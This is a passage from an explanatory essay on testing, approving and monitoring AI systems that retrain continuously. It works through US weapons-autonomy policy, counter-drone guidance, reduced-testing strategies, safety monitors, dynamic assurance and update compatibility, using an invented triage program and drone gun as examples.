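The EU Act excludes purely military systems. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. They must review it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review.

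The drone gun would probably not need it. The directive exempts weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption depends on how the military uses the gun, so sending it to hunt drones elsewhere could end the exemption.

Under the directive, any change to the system after the first operational tests must go through appropriate tests to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive has no separate rule for learning, so nightly retraining presumably counts as such a change. Testers must also look for new operating states and characterise the weapon's behaviour in each one, as the Pentagon's head of operational testing directs. The whole weapon may need new operational tests if there is a change to the state transition matrix, which describes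 how the system can move from one state to another.

Suppose the gun has four states: searching, tracking, waiting for the operator and firing. An update that let it go straight from tracking to firing would change the matrix. An update that made it track birds as well as drones could leave the states and the possible moves between them unchanged, although the operator would face a very different weapon. The Department of Defense defines an operating state broadly, as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. If officials counted the learned weights as part of that status, the gun would enter a new state every night.

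The requirements described here come from the January 2023 text of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. A revised directive could treat learning differently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to the definitions, which help determine which weapons need senior review.

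NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the English version of the Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine revised in April that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If operators do end up monitoring actions that the machine starts, they will have less time to notice changes in its behaviour.

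A counter-drone memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 is closer to the example. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected copy in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This is reasonable for a gun that another service has already reviewed and whose software does not change. If the software retrains every night, someone would have to test each new version to learn whether it creates new risk. Under the memo, commanders must also weigh the risk of delay.

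### Ways to need fewer tests

None of the three regimes requires 109,135 runs a year. A company can reduce the number by several methods, each of which relies on an assumption. The table applies four of these methods to the invented program, with the same target of fewer than 1% failures.

| Approach | Clean runs needed in a year |
|---|---|
| Full test after every nightly update | 109,135 |
| Freezing, with a new version every three months | 1,196 |
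| Limits on permitted change | 598 |
| Testing only the cases where behaviour changed | 22,133 |
| Separate safety monitor | 21,549 |

Freezing the program requires few tests because the evidence for a version remains valid while that version is in use. This approach relies on the cases in service staying similar to those in the test.

Limits on permitted change can work nearly as well. Suppose the program gives each patient a score and marks those above a threshold as urgent. The scoring is frozen, and only the threshold can move, between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the threshold can add missed patients and remove false alarms, but never the reverse. Testers can therefore check for missed patients at 0.8 and for false alarms at 0.6, with 299 runs each, and know that no threshold in between does worse on either count. Few kinds of learning are this orderly. If the weights could move anywhere within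 a range, good results at both ends would not guarantee good results in the middle.

To test only what changed, engineers run the approved version and the new one on a large set of recorded cases and look for different answers. This takes little work, because nobody has to know which answer is right. Suppose a first test of 598 runs has shown that the approved version fails in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the new version answers differently in at most 10%. If the new version then completes 59 runs without failure on cases where the answers differ, engineers can conclude that it fails in fewer than 5% of such cases, which adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. This assumes that the recorded cases include every kind of situation in which the behaviour changed. Engineers can't choose the cases by looking at what the program most recently trained on, because training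 on one situation can alter behaviour in another. If the versions come to differ in more than 10% of cases, the company needs to run a new full test.

A safety monitor is a separate component that checks the learning component and overrides it when it errs. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe a self-taxiing aircraft whose neural network estimates its position from optical sensors. A monitor checks the system while it runs, backups can take over from the controller or the network, and emergency braking is available if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line.

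If the monitor never changes, its test results stay valid while the network learns. If 14 tests with deliberate errors show that the monitor misses fewer than 20% of errors, and 59 runs a night show that the learning part errs in fewer than 5% of cases, then fewer than 1% of cases end in failure. Each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined figure is nearer 90%. The same applies to testing only changed cases. The calculation assumes that the monitor will recognise new kinds of error as well as old ones, and that the system has a safe alternative when the monitor detects an error. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake, but a gun that stops firing during an attack leaves the base exposed.

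Staged release moves some of the testing into real use. The company installs the new version in one hospital, watches the results, and returns to the old version if errors rise. This assumes that the first hospital resembles the others, that failures show up quickly, and that patients can tolerate the early ones. If doctors learn only after 30 days whether the program wrongly ranked a patient as low-risk, a program that learns every night will have changed 30 times by then. The company would have to hold each version for at least a month before releasing it more widely, which removes most of the benefit of nightly learning. Returning to the old version also cannot undo harm already done, such as a shot at the wrong aircraft.

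### Monitoring after approval

All three regimes rely on someone noticing when a system starts to go wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined how well this works in a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended
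- **Operations:** whether the service stays consistent
- **Human factors:** how people and the system interact
- **Security:** whether it can withstand attack and misuse
- **Compliance:** whether it follows the rules
- **Large-scale impacts:** what it does to society more widely

The practitioners consulted agreed that monitoring was necessary but had no settled methods for it. They had trouble detecting drift, lacked baselines for comparison, and often had no correct answers to check outputs against. They also did not agree on how often to re-evaluate a system or what should trigger a re-evaluation. One participant asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the monitoring of drift. This is a serious question for a program that retrains every night, because each intervention changes what the next day's results describe.

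Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest they may be relatively underexplored. Participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they use a system. A dashboard that counts only the triage program's errors would not show that nurses had stopped checking its rankings. The report collects problems and opinions but tests no monitoring method, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find hard than of what works. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme treats monitoring a robot and defining its safe response to a change as separate tasks, and lists guidance only for monitoring.

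Denney and Pai propose dynamic assurance as a way to connect monitoring to approval. The term means continued, justified confidence that a system's risk matches the level originally approved. Their method starts from the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, and attaches measurable indicators to its claims. Each indicator has a quantity to measure, a threshold and the amount of use over which the threshold applies. For example, the taxiing aircraft may run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations.

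It would take about three million accident-free operations to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below one in a million. Dynamic assurance therefore also tracks earlier warning signs, such as how often the neural network fails to disengage when it should. If these failures become more common, the risk has probably risen, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

Denney and Pai mainly study practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margins in everyday use. An airport might let aircraft stray further from the centre line in good weather to speed up traffic, see no accidents, and loosen the limit again. This can happen even with a frozen system, because people change the safeguards around it. The paper concentrates on measuring how risk has changed, and its examples use illustrative numbers. Its indicators could also help with a system that learns, provided the system does not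 train on them. An operator would still need a rule for deciding when to stop the system.

### Keeping the evidence or keeping up with the world

Freezing a system keeps its test evidence valid only while there is no dataset shift. Suppose a frozen triage program fails in 4% of patients with influenza and 0.5% of the others. When 5% of patients have influenza, it fails in about 0.7% of cases and meets the 1% limit. In an epidemic, when 30% have influenza, it fails in about 1.6% of cases and exceeds the limit.

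This is the best argument for letting the program learn, and it is stronger for weapons because their opponents change tactics on purpose. Directive 3000.09 reflects it by requiring officials to verify, before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A ban on all changes would leave known faults in place.

Instead of letting the program learn, the hospital could keep two frozen versions, one tested on ordinary patients and one on epidemic conditions. Testing both would take 598 runs. Engineers argued similarly for preset gains in the X-15. This approach works for conditions somebody has foreseen, provided that staff know when to switch. For conditions nobody foresaw, the company could let a copy of the program learn each night and install it only when the frozen version's results begin to slip. That seems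 a better default for both the hospital and the base than automatic installation, since most nights bring nothing new enough to justify fresh tests.

### Average performance and operators' expectations

A test of average performance would not catch an incompatible update like the one in Bansal and colleagues' game. Suppose the approved triage program misses 5 in 100 urgent patients, all of them people with diabetes whose heart attacks cause no pain. The nurses know this and check those patients themselves. After an update, the program recognises these patients but misses 5 young people with internal bleeding, whom the nurses don't check. The program still finds 95% of urgent patients, so it passes the test in the change control plan, but the department now misses five patients it would have caught before the update.

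The rules differ in how much they would help these nurses, or the operator of the gun.

| Rule | Average performance or safety | Operator's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Protected, if the tests resemble real use | Protected only if the tests also count new errors |
| EU rule on planned changes | Protected, if the plan is specific | Partly protected, because the instructions must describe planned changes |
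| EU duty on feedback loops | Protected against one cause of decline | Protected only against drift from that cause |
| US retesting of weapons | Critical safety features protected | Protected only if the tests reveal the change and operators hear of it |
| US rules on operator training and displays | Protected indirectly | Protected, if training keeps up with updates |

The weapons directive comes closest to protecting operators' expectations. It requires training that lets operators understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do, displays that give clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must review the training periodically. If a gun changed every night and its training were reviewed once a year, the training could be up to 364 updates out of date.

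The EU instructions come before any change, so a nurse could learn from them that the program will adjust to local patients, but not that it has been missing internal bleeding since this morning. FDA labelling could have the same limit if the company updates it less often than the program changes.

A regulator could close much of this gap by adding update compatibility to the test protocol. A new version would still have to find 95% of urgent patients, but it would also have to find at least 99% of those that the approved version found. If the patients it no longer found included any recognisable group, the company would have to tell the nurses. The update in the example would fail because it finds only 90 of the 95 patients that the approved version found, or about 94.7%. As with Cursor's frequent releases, nurses would soon stop reading a notice that came every morning, so the company should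 also update less often.
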